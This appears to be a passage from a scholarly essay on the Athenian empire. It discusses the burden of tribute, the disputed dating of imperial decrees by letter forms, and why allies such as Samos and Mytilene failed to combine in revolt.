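Ephesus, one of the larger cities of Ionia, gives a rough idea of the burden. The historian Joshua Nudell reports in his 2023 work on Ionia that Athena's share of the city's tribute was 750 drachmas a year, falling to 600 by 443/2. Her share was a sixtieth, so Ephesus was paying 45,000 drachmas, or 7½ talents, and later 6 talents. Nobody knows how many citizens the city had. The table therefore uses three guesses and shows the higher payment per citizen in days of a rower's pay, at a drachma and at half a drachma a day.

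| Adult male citizens (assumed) | Tribute per citizen per year | Days of a rower's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22.5 drachmas | 23 to 45 |
| 4,000 | 11 drachmas | 11 to 23 |
| 8,000 | 5.6 drachmas | 6 to 11 |

On the middle guess, each citizen would have owed two or three weeks' wages if everyone had paid the same. The tax would have been noticeable but not ruinous, and resident foreigners and visiting merchants may have paid some of it. It was also cheap compared with self-defence. For 7½ talents, Ephesus could have kept the crews of only three triremes at sea for a season, even at the lower rate of pay, and three ships would not have stopped a Persian fleet.

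Citizens probably did not all pay the same. De Ste. Croix supposed that some cities used harbour and market dues and that others taxed their richest inhabitants. If the richest tenth of 4,000 citizens had paid everything, each would have owed about 112 drachmas, which is what a rower might earn in a summer. If 600 Ephesians had rowed for Athens at half a drachma a day, they would have brought home as much silver as the city sent out. Nobody knows how many did row, but the tribute could hurt one part of a city while another part gained from the fleet it paid for. Athens raised the tribute steeply in 425, which increased the burden on whoever was paying.

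### Temples that nobody built

If the tribute had ruined the allies, the remains of their cities should show it. The archaeologist J. M. Cook argued in 1961 that they did. Ionia put up many splendid buildings in the sixth century but very few in the fifth, which he blamed on the cost of paying both Athens and Persia.

Osborne tested this in *Archaeology and the Athenian Empire* (1999), which Low reprints. He accepted that fifth-century Ionia built nothing like the giant sixth-century temples at Samos, Ephesus and Didyma. But he found that being in the empire made little difference, because after the Persian Wars hardly any Greek city except Athens built on a large scale, even outside the empire. Sicilian cities kept building until about 450, and a few small towns in the Peloponnese put up good temples.

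A lack of temples does not show a lack of money either. Chios could send a hundred ships to fight Persia in the 490s, more than Samos or Miletus, yet it never built a giant temple. Thucydides says that in 412 Chios had more slaves than any city but Sparta. On Thasos, excavators found that the Athenian capture of the city had damaged only the walls. A new warehouse for wine jars went up there sometime between 475 and 450.

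Osborne thinks cities built great temples to compete with their neighbours. He also suggests that allies who resented Athens would have promoted their own shrines and festivals in response to the Athenian ones, and that their failure to do so suggests the empire was popular. This last inference is weak, because if cities outside the empire also stopped building, the allies' inactivity need not be explained by Athens. His evidence is good against Cook, but it does not show whether the empire was popular.

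### Ionia without two neat parties

Nudell argues that the common people and the upper class in Ionia each had their own feuds and that members of both could find common ground, contrary to the picture of a people who loved Athens and an upper class who loved Persia. Athens did not always favor democracy either. Chios kept its fleet and its privileges without ever having a democracy, and the Old Oligarch says that Athens once backed the oligarchs at Miletus. In every documented case where a Persian satrap interfered in an Ionian city, people in that city or recently exiled from it had asked him to.

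The Samian war of 440 began the year before as a fight between Samos and Miletus, probably over farmland on the mainland. Miletus was losing and appealed to Athens, as did some private Samians who wanted a new government at home. When Samos refused Athenian arbitration, Athens installed a new government there. The ousted leaders fled to the Persian satrap at Sardis, returned with seven hundred mercenaries and resumed the attack on Miletus. De Ste. Croix read this as a plot by oligarchs with no sign of wider hostility to Athens. Nudell thinks the ousted leaders had some popular support, although Thucydides says they rose against the people. In either version, both Samian factions brought in a foreign power to defeat the other.

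Nudell also believes that through much of the 440s the alliance suited the ruling classes of Ionia. If so, the people who gained from Athens were not always the poor, and de Ste. Croix divided winners from losers too neatly. However, Canevaro and Lewis (2024) argue that recent work strengthens his broader case, including studies of Persian interference, of the empire's economic benefits, and of Greek oligarchy as a reaction against the common people. They add a harm that the debate over popularity had mostly overlooked. "The many" who gained were citizens, and the prosperity that the empire encouraged also enlarged the slave markets, with slaves supplied by poorer regions.

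### When part of a city prefers to be ruled

In a later book, de Ste. Croix conceded that poorer citizens would have had no reason to stay in the empire if their city could be sure of its independence outside it. He thought few cities could be sure of this, because most risked falling to Persia or to other neighbours as soon as Athens was gone. Stein (2023), in *Athens and Its Allies*, quotes this passage beside a remark by the historian P. J. Rhodes that Greek politicians often preferred winning at home with outside help to losing in a free city.

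Diodotus and Phrynichus can therefore both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, a democrat in an allied city values independence under a democracy at 10, Athenian rule under a democracy at 6, and independence under an oligarchy at 0. He would rather be free than ruled, as Phrynichus said. But if he thinks a revolt has a better than 40 per cent chance of bringing the oligarchs to power, staying with Athens is the better choice, and he will behave as Diodotus said. An oligarch who likes Athenian-backed democracy least of the three will want to leave whatever the odds.

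Brasidas seems to have understood this. When he asked the people of Acanthus to leave the Athenian alliance in 424, he promised not to hand the city to either party. In effect, he was offering the democrats independence without rule by the oligarchs. The Acanthians voted to let him in, though he had also threatened their grape harvest. At Scione, even people who had opposed the revolt came to support it. But a Spartan commander soon took charge at Torone, which Brasidas had also won, and this gave anyone who had believed his promise reason to doubt it.

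Many of the allied cities were divided over whether to stay in the league, and whoever governed made the decision. Theories of alliances usually leave out such divisions and treat each member as a single actor that stays or leaves according to its interests. Athens could hold a divided city by keeping its supporters in power there, which cost far less than occupying it. Stein notes that most subject cities had neither a garrison nor Athenian settlers. The fleet must partly explain how Athens held them without either, as de Romilly would say, but it could not be everywhere.

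The same division existed between large cities and their smaller neighbours. By 443/2, when Ephesus's payment fell, Pygela and Isinda, two small places that had depended on Ephesus, had begun to pay Athens separately. Together they paid slightly less than Ephesus had saved. Pygela was now subject to Athens, across the sea, instead of neighbouring Ephesus. Nudell writes that for nearly two centuries afterwards, Ephesus tried to regain Pygela, and the Pygelans kept looking for stronger allies to prevent it.

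## What the inscriptions and coins show about when control hardened

Historians can follow Pygela's payments because the Athenians recorded them on stone, and inscriptions should also show when Athens tightened its hold on its allies. If the harshest measures date from the 450s and 440s, it did so as the war with Persia was ending and many allies were losing their reason to pay. If they date from the 420s, the cause was more likely the cost of fighting Sparta, and Athens had kept the League together for some twenty years after the Persian war with few new means of control.

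Few of the decrees carry a date. They usually open with the tribe whose councillors were on duty, the secretary and the chairman, but these changed too often to be much help in dating them. Russell Meiggs explains in *The Dating of Fifth-century Attic Inscriptions* (1966) that decrees did not regularly include the archon, the official after whom the Athenians named the year, until 421.

It is also hard to date the change because few documents survive from the League's first twenty years. Lambert (2017), in *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*, counts about 230 surviving decrees from the half-century after 454, but only two on the Acropolis that scholars can confidently date earlier. The first surviving orders to allies may therefore reflect a new habit of carving decrees in stone rather than a change in how Athens treated its allies.

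### Reading the tribute lists

The lists of Athena's sixtieth are dated. The first slab, nearly four metres high, covers 454/3 to 440/39, and a slightly smaller one continues to 432/1. After that each year had its own stone, and very little of these stones survives. Another possible reason for the missing list of 449/8 is a scandal in which Athens executed some of the Hellenotamiai over lost money.

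In 442/1 Athena's one-sixtieth share of the payment from Chalcis was 300 drachmas, so the full payment was 18,000 drachmas, or three talents. Lambert thinks Chalcis had perhaps 6,500 adult male citizens, so the city paid a little under three drachmas per citizen, about three days' pay for a rower at the higher rate. In 425/4 Athens raised the demand to ten talents, or just over nine drachmas per citizen.

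*British Museum Decrees of the Council and Assembly* (Lambert 2020) gives the entry for Hestiaea in 447/6, shortly before the revolt of Euboea, as 16 drachmas and 4 obols. The entries recorded one-sixtieth of each payment, so Hestiaea paid 1,000 drachmas, a sixth of a talent. Unless this was only an instalment, Hestiaea can hardly have revolted over the cost of tribute.

The tribute of Thasos rose from three talents a year in the early 440s to thirty by the end of the decade, but this does not prove that Athens had become that much more demanding. Athens had taken the city's mine and other mainland possessions after the revolt of 465, and may have given some of the income back. Or Thasos may have finished paying the money it owed for the revolt. Either change would have let the city afford a higher tribute.

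### The totals and the assessment of 425/4

| Date | Talents a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 478/7 | 460 | First assessment, according to Thucydides |
| 454/3 to 432/1 | About 350 to 400 | Payments implied by the tribute lists |
| 431 | 600 | Income from the allies, according to Pericles in Thucydides |
| 425/4 | Probably 1,460 to 1,499 | New assessment, on stone |
| After 421 | More than 1,200 | Receipts, according to the orator Andocides in 391 |

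Athens reassessed the cities every four years, yet the total in the tribute lists stayed fairly steady for more than twenty years. The end of the Persian war brought no lasting cut in the allies' tribute, but no increase either. Lambert suggests that Thucydides' figures are higher because he gives what Athens assessed, while the lists record what it collected.

The total for 425/4 is partly broken away, and the surviving numerals would also fit 960 to 999 talents. Lambert prefers the higher reading because most of the cities and districts whose figures survive were charged at least three times what they had paid before the war. Three times 350 is already 1,050, so the lower reading is hard to defend. Athens may not have collected the full amount, since the list has more than 400 names, about twice as many as are known to have paid in any one year. It includes Melos, which was still outside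 the League, at fifteen talents, and cities on the Black Sea for the first time.

Thoudippos proposed the reassessment, probably in the summer of 425. His decree sent heralds around the empire to summon envoys from every city. Ten assessors had ten days to set the new amounts and faced a fine for each day they were late, and the whole process was to end about two months after the envoys were due. No city was to pay less than before unless its land was too poor. An Athenian court apparently heard disputes, and part of a speech survives that the orator Antiphon wrote for the people of Samothrace. They pleaded that their island was high, rugged and mostly useless for farming.

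The decree's stated reason for the increase was that the tribute had "become too little". That summer Athens had forces at Pylos in the Peloponnese, in Sicily, at Corcyra and near Corinth, and it did not wait for the next regular assessment. Lambert finds the decree harsher towards Athenian officials than towards the allies. Each councillor on duty faced a fine of 10,000 drachmas, about 27 years' pay at a drachma a day, if his group failed to bring the matter to the Assembly. But the allies had to find the money, and an Athenian court heard their objections. The increase is the best-dated sign of a heavier burden, and it came during the war with Sparta.

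### Terms for Erythrae and Chalcis

The earlier decrees deal with one city at a time. At Erythrae, probably in the late 450s, Athens set up a democratic Council of 120 men chosen by lot. Its members swore loyalty to the people of Athens and of the allied cities, and promised not to take back exiles who had fled to the Persians unless Athens agreed. Erythrae also had to send grain to the Panathenaea, Athena's festival, for its citizens who attended. Athens was interfering closely in the city's government, but Persia was still an enemy nearby, and the oath was to the allies as well as to Athens.

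Historians usually connect the Chalcis decree with the settlement of Euboea in 446. The Chalcidians had to swear, in Lambert's translation, "I shall not revolt from the People of Athens". They promised to denounce anyone who did, to help defend Athens, and to pay whatever tribute they persuaded the Athenians to accept. The oath ended with a promise to obey the Athenian People and did not mention the allies. Every man of military age had to take it or lose his citizen rights and property, and officials listed the names of those who swore. Athens kept the hostages it had taken. Chalcis could still call its own officials to account, but cases involving exile, death or loss of citizen rights went on appeal to Athens.

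Athenian councillors and jurors also swore not to expel the Chalcidians or destroy their city, and not to execute, exile or imprison anyone without trial unless the Athenian People authorised it. They promised to bring a Chalcidian embassy before the Assembly within ten days if possible. All this held only "while the Chalkidians obey the Athenian People". These exceptions were large, though a city that had just lost a revolt might have expected worse. Fragments of another decree, probably from about the same time, set rules for Hestiaea, where Athenian settlers had replaced the inhabitants. They cover lawsuits, local judges and ferry fares between Hestiaea, Chalcis and the mainland.

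Plutarch says that Pericles also expelled the Hippobotae from Chalcis in 446, and de Ste. Croix relied on this when he suggested that the rich had led the revolt. Lambert thinks Plutarch is mistaken. Herodotus describes Athens taking the Hippobotae's land in 506, and Thucydides implies that in 446 Athens expelled only the people of Hestiaea. If Lambert is right, there is no evidence of who led the revolt at Chalcis.

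The change from "the Athenians and the allies" in the Erythrae oath to Athens alone in the Chalcis oath may not mark the moment when the League became an empire. Chalcis had certainly revolted and was close to Athens, while Erythrae was across the Aegean and may not have revolted at all, so the wording may reflect their different circumstances. The oath that Athens imposed on Samos in 439 also seems to have mentioned the allies, though the inscription is fragmentary.

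### The three-bar sigma

For much of the twentieth century, scholars dated undated decrees partly by the shapes of their letters. The Greek letter sigma normally has four bars, but older Athenian inscriptions often have a three-bar form. Scholars believed that masons stopped carving the three-bar sigma on public documents in about 446 and the tailed rho in about 438. They therefore dated imperial decrees with three-bar sigmas to the early 440s or before, which placed several of them close to the end of the Persian war.

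The British scholar Harold Mattingly argued against the rule from 1961, saying that the language and circumstances of many of these decrees suited the 420s. According to Peter's Ancient History and Religion Pages, the American epigrapher Benjamin Meritt and the British historian H. T. Wade-Gery replied in 1962 that the rule was not self-evident but was "true in fact". The rule was a generalisation from stones with known dates, so one stone firmly dated later could disprove it.

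The test case was an alliance between Athens and Egesta, a non-Greek city in western Sicily. The thirteen sigmas that survive on the stone all have three bars, and the decree named the year's archon. But the slab later served as a threshold, and the door wore away all but the last two letters of his name, *-on*. Many editors restored Habron, the archon of 458/7. Mattingly proposed Antiphon, the archon of 418/7, forty years later.

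In *Athens' Alliance with Egesta in the Year of Antiphon*, Chambers, Gallucci and Spanos (1990) measured letter spacing to identify the two worn letters before *-on*. The mason had set his letters in columns, with a narrow letter such as iota near the middle of its column and a broad one such as beta starting further left. The distance from a clear iota to the start of the third letter after it was usually about 4.0 centimetres. From a broad letter it was normally greater, 4.46 centimetres in their example. From the doubtful upright stroke it was 4.09 centimetres, which suits the iota of Antiphon and not the beta of Habron.

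They then photographed the stone under different lights and used computers to sharpen the contrast. They also shone a laser through the marble from behind, because they thought the chisel had disturbed the crystals below the surface. A rounded shape appeared that could be the phi of Antiphon but not a rho.

The measurements are more persuasive than the computer enhancement because anyone can check them, whereas a person still has to decide whether a sharpened mark is a letter or damage. Chambers and colleagues also had to explain why the Egestan envoys in Thucydides, who asked Athens for help in the winter of 416/5, never mention an alliance made two years before. They concluded that Thucydides, who was in exile, had not heard of it. Their date is easier to explain than 458/7, when Athens was fighting in Egypt and had little obvious reason to ally with a city in western Sicily.

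Most scholars accepted the name Antiphon, and Attic Inscriptions Online prints it in *Reaffirmed alliance with Egesta, 418/7 BC*. But according to *What Are the Right Dating Criteria for Fifth-Century Attic Texts?* (1999), the epigrapher Alan Henry argued that nobody could be certain of the letters and that scholars should keep the rule until they had undeniable proof against it.

If a mason used three-bar sigmas in 418/7, the letter no longer proves that a decree is early, and each decree has to be dated from other evidence. Some other letter shapes still help with dating. For example, the letter nu leans sharply forward on a British Museum fragment of a decree about Erythrae, and Lambert knows of no securely studied mason who carved it that way after the early 440s.

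### Which decrees moved

The clearest change in dating is to a decree on collecting tribute, proposed by Kleinias. Editors used to place it in the early 440s or the 430s. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about tribute of Delian League ("Kleinias' decree")* now dates it to 425/4 or a little later. The decree was meant to stop silver disappearing on the way to Athens. Each city had to write the amount on a tablet and seal it with an official token, and the Council would read the tablet when the silver arrived. After the Dionysia in spring, the Hellenotamiai told the Assembly which cities had paid in full. Four men then went out to deliver receipts and demand any unpaid tribute. Any Athenian or ally could bring a charge against someone who cheated.

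Evidence independent of the sigma supports the later date. Kleinias' decree punishes offences over the "cow and panoply" (a suit of armour) that cities brought to Athens. A second decree of Thoudippos, from 425/4, required all the reassessed cities to bring these to the Great Panathenaea. Mattingly noticed the connection in 1961. Some Athenian colonies already had a similar duty, so a defender of the early date could say that Kleinias was referring to an older custom. But his decree treats it as a duty of the tribute-paying cities generally, and Thoudippos' decree is the obvious origin of that wider duty.

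The related decree of Kleonymos made each city choose its own tribute collectors and had the names of defaulters read out in public. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about the tribute of the Delian League ("Kleonymos' Decree")* dates it to about 428 to 425. If the order of the decrees is right, Athens first made the cities responsible for collection, then raised the amount, then tightened the checks on delivery, all within a few years.

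The date given to a decree for Colophon, on the coast of Asia Minor, has also moved. P. J. Rhodes, a leading historian of Athens, used to put it at about 447 but later leaned towards 428/7, the year in which Thucydides places an Athenian intervention there. The Colophonians living alongside the new colonists apparently had to swear loyalty to Athens alone, but that part of the text is partly a modern restoration. An article on the sigma dispute, *'Epigraphically the Twenties are too late…'*, warns that only the text without such restorations counts as evidence. An editor who already has a date in mind may fill a gap to match it.

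Mattingly also wanted to move the Chalcis decree to 424/3. The later writer Philochorus mentions an Athenian campaign in Euboea that year, and the decree names a Hierokles who is probably the oracle-monger Aristophanes mocked in a comedy of 421. Lambert replies that Hierokles could have been active for twenty-five years and that Thucydides mentions no revolt at Chalcis in 424/3. Thucydides' account of 446 fits the decree well. He says Pericles expelled the people of Hestiaea and settled with the other cities by agreement, and in the decree Chalcis receives the same oath as Eretria and a promise that its people will not be expelled. Lambert does not regard the question as closed, but 446 is the better date.

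His wider objection is that Mattingly had Athens growing steadily harsher, with the worst measures coming in the Peloponnesian War. Finley's comparison of Cimon at Eion with Cleon on Mytilene counts against using harshness to date a decree either early or late. A decree's severity could depend on the city it concerned, how far that city was from Athens and what the city had just done.

### Coins, weights and measures

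Athens also ordered its allies to use Athenian silver coins, weights and measures. The surviving copies of the decree, found in several allied cities, are all incomplete. Under the decree, anyone who proposed allowing foreign coinage faced death. It also added a clause to the Athenian Council's oath, in which members promised to punish anyone in the cities who struck silver coins and did not use Athenian coins, weights or measures.

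The copy found on the island of Cos has three-bar sigmas, so the old rule dated the decree to the early 440s. Without the rule, Mattingly's date of about 425/4 is possible, and so is a later one. In Aristophanes' *Birds*, staged in 414, a man selling decrees tells the new city of the birds to use the same measures and weights as an obscure town in the north. The joke suggests that the audience knew of some such law by then, but we can't tell from it how old the law was.

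The coins might have shown when Athens passed the decree if allied mints had all stopped at once. The German scholar Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, writing soon after Germany had become an empire with a common currency, read the decree as an order for one imperial coinage. Numismatists who accepted this reading then used the decree's supposed date to date coins, so those coins cannot now be used as evidence for the date of the decree.

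Thomas Figueira argued in *The Power of Money* (1998) that Athens required the allies to accept its coins but did not forbid them to strike their own. The clause in the Council's oath allows this reading, since it links striking silver with refusing to use Athenian money. Lisa Kallet and John Kroll, in *The Athenian Empire: Using Coins as Sources* (2020), examine the allies' coinages, which ended at different times. Many small mints stopped around the middle of the century, while Chios and some cities in Thrace went on striking silver. Cyzicus, near the Hellespont, continued to issue coins of electrum, an alloy of gold and silver.

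A small city could have stopped minting without being ordered to. Athens had its own silver mines and produced huge numbers of coins, which merchants accepted all over the Aegean. Once a city's traders used Athenian money and its tribute went to Athens, a local mint may have seemed an unnecessary expense. The closing of a mint therefore shows how far Athenian money had spread, but it is poor evidence that Athens had banned local coins. The decree, however, is clearly coercive whatever happened at the mints, because it set a death penalty for proposing the use of foreign coins.

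### The early sequence and the late one

The two datings have more in common than the long dispute suggests. The table leaves out measures that nobody has tried to redate, such as the sieges of Naxos and Thasos.

| Period | Early dating | Late dating |
|---|---|---|
| Late 450s | Settlement of Erythrae | Settlement of Erythrae |
| 440s | Coin decree; Kleinias on collection; Colophon; Chalcis | Chalcis |
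| 428 to 425 | Kleonymos on collectors; Thoudippos on reassessment | Colophon; Kleonymos; Thoudippos |
| After 425/4 | No major new rules | Kleinias; coin decree |

If the decrees are early, Athens made rules for the whole alliance within a few years of the last campaign against Persia. That would fit the idea that it needed compulsion once the common cause had gone. If they are late, Athens dealt with cities one at a time until the war with Sparta, then made rules for all of them when it was short of money. The evidence now favours a late date for the Kleinias decree and probably for the Colophon decree, while the date of the coin decree remains open. In 413, in still greater difficulty, Athens replaced the tribute with a five per cent duty on goods carried by sea, hoping to raise more.

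The war with Sparta therefore explains most of the increase in tribute and many of the new rules for collecting it, but not Athens' refusal to let allies leave, which came earlier. Athens sent the army that recovered Euboea in 446, and if the usual date of the Chalcis decree is right, the Chalcidians swore to obey the Athenian People some fifteen years before the war began.

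## Why the allies did not combine to leave

Well over a hundred cities paid tribute to Athens, and many had reason to resent it, but the Athenians never had to deal with them as a body. Each city that lost a revolt made its own terms with Athens, as Chalcis did. On Waltz's reasoning, the weaker members should have combined against the strongest. They had the money to do so, since they were already paying for much of the fleet that Athens used to control them.

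### The Mytileneans' case

In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides gives one ally's explanation at length, in a speech by envoys from Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos. Mytilene had recently revolted and needed help, and its envoys spoke to the Spartans and their allies at Olympia in the summer of 428, just after the games.

Mytilene's envoys said they had joined the alliance to free Greeks from Persia, and had followed Athens loyally until they saw it ease off the war and start subduing its partners. After that, they said, they could not trust Athens to spare them. They argued that an alliance is safe only when both sides fear each other equally, because a side that wants to encroach then sees that the odds are against it. By 428 Mytilene and Chios were the only allies still sending ships as independent states. Athens was growing stronger, and Mytilene had fewer states it could turn to for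 help.

The envoys said the allies had let this happen because so many of them had votes that they could not unite to defend themselves. Athens had also led the stronger cities against the weaker ones first and left the strong until last, "stripped of their natural allies". If it had begun with Mytilene, the other cities would still have had their own forces and a centre to rally round. The independence of a few members also helped Athens justify its attacks, because people would suppose that a city with its own vote would not have joined one unless the victim was in the wrong.

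The envoys ended by claiming the right to act first, because Athens could strike whenever it liked and Mytilene could not.

Mytilene's envoys were asking for rescue, so they had reason to make their city look innocent and Athens look weak. They did not mention that Mytilene had been forcing the rest of Lesbos into one state under its own rule. Methymna, another city on Lesbos, had reported this to Athens, as had the nearby island of Tenedos. The envoys also left out the siege of Samos twelve years earlier, when, according to Diodorus, Mytilenean ships fought on the Athenian side. Blaming the number of votes for the allies' failure to combine was convenient for a city with that record.

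The Mytilenean envoys were right that Athens dealt with its allies one or two at a time while the others stayed out of it or helped Athens. But Thucydides' own narrative does not show Athens starting with the weakest allies and working up, since Naxos and Thasos, two of the strongest islands, were among the first it subdued.

Their remark about votes is unclear. So many cities may have been unable to agree in the assembly on anything Athens opposed, or the small cities may have voted as Athens wished because they feared it or their larger neighbours. Either could explain why nobody stopped the siege of Naxos. But the assembly apparently stopped meeting once the treasury left Delos, so voting can hardly explain why the allies did not combine in 440 or 428.

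Cleon, who wanted Athens to execute the men of Mytilene, used some of the same facts against them. He said he could make allowances for cities that revolted because they could not bear Athenian rule. But Mytilene had its own walls, fleet and independence, and Athens had honoured it, so he called the revolt "deliberate and wanton aggression". Both sides agreed that Athens had treated Mytilene well. This makes the envoys' account of their motive easier to believe, since a present injury would have been a better excuse for revolt than fear of a future one.

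### Samos, 440–439

The allies had a better chance of combining in 440, when Samos, Chios and Lesbos all still had fleets. The Open Greek and Latin Project's *Digital Hill* sets out the accounts of the Samian revolt by Thucydides, Diodorus and Plutarch. Samian exiles returned with seven hundred mercenaries, rescued a hundred hostages the Athenians had held on Lemnos, and handed the Athenian garrison over to Pissuthnes, the Persian satrap at Sardis. Byzantium revolted at the same time.

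Athens sent sixty ships against Samos. Sixteen went to watch for a Phoenician fleet in Persian service and to summon help from Chios and Lesbos. The other forty-four defeated seventy Samian ships, twenty of them transports. After reinforcements arrived, the Athenians built three walls around the city and blockaded it by sea. Pericles heard that the Phoenicians were coming and took sixty ships to Caria to meet them. While he was away, the Samians sailed out, beat the ships he had left behind, and controlled the sea around their island for fourteen days, bringing in whatever they liked. When he returned, the Athenians blockaded them again. The Samians surrendered in the ninth month of the siege, pulled down their walls, handed over their ships, gave hostages and agreed to repay the cost of the war in instalments.

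Thucydides' figures add up to 160 Athenian ships and 55 from Chios and Lesbos sent against Samos, which had about fifty warships. If the Chians and Lesbians had joined Samos with the same 55, Athens would have faced about 105 ships and had three islands to blockade. Plutarch cites Thucydides as saying that Samos alone came very close to taking control of the sea from Athens.

The war was also expensive. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Payments for Athens' war against Samos, 440-439 BC* translates the damaged accounts, which list sums of at least 128, 368 and 908 talents and a total of at least 1,400. That is about three and a half years' tribute from the whole alliance, and would have paid the crews of some 155 triremes for nine months at a drachma a day per man, which is plausible for a force of this size. Diodorus says that Pericles made the Samians pay 200 talents for the siege, far less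 than it cost if the accounts are right. Nieto, in *El cálculo de los gastos y la indemnización de Samos*, thinks the war probably lasted from June 440 to January or February 439.

To leave the alliance, Samos needed a patron outside it, and Pissuthnes was a poor one. He lent men, and Plutarch says he had earlier offered Pericles ten thousand gold coins to spare the city, but no source describes the Phoenician fleet arriving. Diodorus says Pissuthnes hoped to control the island himself, so the Samians might have exchanged Athenian rule for his. Sparta did not help either. In a speech that Thucydides sets a few years later, Corinthian envoys tell the Athenians that Sparta's allies had been divided over whether to support Samos. The Corinthians claim to have argued that every leading city should be free to punish its own allies.

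### Mytilene, 428–427

The Lesbians had wanted to revolt before the war with Sparta began, but the Spartans would not accept them. By 428 they were building ships, walls and harbour moles and waiting for grain and archers from the Black Sea. Informers from Methymna, Tenedos and Mytilene itself warned the Athenians, who were suffering from the plague and at first refused to believe them. When an embassy failed to stop the preparations, Athens sent forty ships to catch the Mytileneans at a festival outside their walls. A man from Athens warned them in time, but the revolt had begun before they were ready, and Athens seized the ten Mytilenean triremes serving with its fleet.

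The Spartans took Mytilene into their alliance and planned to haul ships across the Isthmus of Corinth to attack Athens by land and sea. Their own allies were slow to appear because they were busy with the harvest and tired of campaigning. Mytilene's envoys at Olympia had said that Athens would probably have no ships to spare, but the Athenians manned a hundred more with citizens and resident foreigners and raided the Peloponnese without recalling the fleet from Lesbos. The Spartans concluded that the Lesbians had misled them and went home. A thousand Athenian soldiers rowed themselves to Lesbos and walled Mytilene in, and the city surrendered in 427, before the forty ships that Sparta later sent had arrived.

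After Mytilene revolted, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the city's adult men and enslave the women and children. It changed its mind the next day, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the killing. The Athenians still executed more than a thousand men whom they held responsible. According to Thucydides, they also took the fleet, pulled down the walls and divided all the land on Lesbos, except Methymna's, into 3,000 plots. They reserved 300 for the gods and assigned the rest to Athenians by drawing lots. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid 200 drachmas a year in rent for each plot. The 2,700 Athenian plots therefore brought in 90 talents a year, nearly a quarter of what the whole alliance had been paying before the war. Each Athenian holder received as much as a rower could earn in 200 days at the higher rate of a drachma a day. Mytilene's envoys had correctly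 warned at Olympia that Athens' revenue would grow if it defeated them.

### One, ten or fifty rebels

Samos and Mytilene both revolted and lost, but each tied up an Athenian fleet for months. Athens might not have been able to suppress several such revolts at once, but no city could count on the others to join it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 150 equal cities. For each city, staying in the alliance is worth 0, leaving successfully is worth 4, and losing a siege is worth −12. Athens can besiege ten cities at a time and chooses among the rebels at random. If a city revolts along with ten others, its chance of being besieged is 10 in 11, and its average result is 4 × 1/11 − 12 × 10/11, or about −10.5. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a weakened Athens that can besiege only two cities.

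| Other cities in revolt | Chance of a siege (Athens can besiege ten) | Average result of joining | Chance of a siege (Athens can besiege two) | Average result of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −12 | 100% | −12 |
| 10 | 91% | −10.5 | 18% | +1.1 |
| 50 | 20% | +0.9 | 4% | +3.4 |

A city should join a revolt only if doing so is worth more than staying, which has a value of 0. That takes more than forty rebels in all when Athens is strong, but only nine when it is weak. All 150 cities would be better off leaving together, but each does best to wait until enough others have left, so nobody leaves if they all wait.

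Even if fifty cities revolted, the next might still not join them. If the revolt is likely to defeat Athens, a city that stays out of it will be free anyway, without risking a siege. If it is not, joining is dangerous.

The example leaves out two things that made revolt riskier. Athens could attack whichever city revolted first instead of choosing a target at random, and it could call on the ships of allies that had not revolted, as it did against Samos. A city that refused to send ships was in effect revolting too, and had to make the same calculation.

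The cities could have agreed on a date to revolt, but planning it meant telling people who might inform Athens. On Lesbos, a few informers did, and Athens sent forty ships before the rebels had finished their walls.

### The sea and the neighbours

The Old Oligarch, who wrote the *Constitution of the Athenians* wrongly attributed to Xenophon, thought geography kept the allies apart. Subjects of a land power can gather men from several small cities and fight as one army. Islanders cannot, because the sea separates them and their rulers control it. If they did gather unnoticed on one island, he says, they would starve. On the mainland, Athens ruled large cities through fear and small ones through need, since every city had to import or export something. He adds that the Athenian people preferred their allies to have just enough to live on and to be too busy working to plot.

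The two great revolts, at Samos and Mytilene, support the Old Oligarch's point about food. Mytilene was waiting for grain ships when Athens struck, and the Samians stocked up during the two weeks when they controlled the sea around them. But he overstates how completely the sea separated the allies. Samians crossed to the mainland and returned with mercenaries, and envoys from Mytilene slipped past an Athenian fleet to reach Sparta. In 440 Samos, Chios and Lesbos had their own warships and could have joined forces by sea, but Chios and Lesbos sent their ships to help Athens.

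Many small cities also had more to fear from a neighbour than from Athens. Miletus had called in Athens against Samos, and Methymna informed on Mytilene to avoid being absorbed into a Mytilenean state. Methymna's greatest threat was Mytilene, about a day's march away, whereas Waltz would expect it to be the strongest power. Athens could hold Mytilene off, and Methymna was the only city on Lesbos to keep all its land.

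### Kierstead on collective action

Some historians think it is wrong to ask only why the allies put up with Athens. Kierstead (2016), in *The Delian and Second Athenian Leagues*, applies the theory of collective action, which deals with groups whose members all want something but would each rather not contribute to it. As Gianluca Notari summarises the argument in a review in Bettalli and Franchi's *Storia Militare Antica* (2024), the allies wanted security and access to markets. Large groups usually need coercion to get such things, and the League had about 400 members, so it gave Athens wide powers. The allies "collaborated in their own subordination" because they valued what Athens provided. They also accepted its right to coerce members that benefited without contributing, and often helped it to do so. The burden fell mainly on the strong. Fewer than a third of the members paid nearly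 90 per cent of the tribute, and Kierstead thinks Athens itself carried a disproportionate share.

This explains why Chios and Lesbos sent ships against Samos better than the Mytileneans' claim of deception does. It also fits the quarrel that started that war, because an alliance that let its members fight each other over farmland would not have provided much security. But neither Mytilene nor Samos was a free rider. Mytilene had ten triremes serving with the Athenian fleet when its revolt began, and Samos had kept up a navy for the League's use. Chios and Lesbos might also have sent their ships out of fear of being next, so the ships do not show that they thought the war legitimate.

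The number of allies is also a weaker explanation than it looks. The figure of 400 matches the long assessment list of 425/4, not the smaller number of cities known to have paid. More importantly, just three allies, Samos, Chios and Lesbos, could have given Athens serious trouble in 440, yet they failed to combine. Chios and Lesbos still had privileges that Samos was about to lose, and neither could be sure that the other would act. If the Mytileneans learned from what happened to Samos, they did so too late, since by 428 Chios was the only other ally with a fleet.

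### The revolts of 412

In 413 Athens lost its expedition to Sicily, with a large part of its fleet and many of its best crews. If fear of punishment had kept the allies in the league, many should have left once Athens was weakened, and many did. Low describes the revolts of 412 as the beginning of the end of the war.

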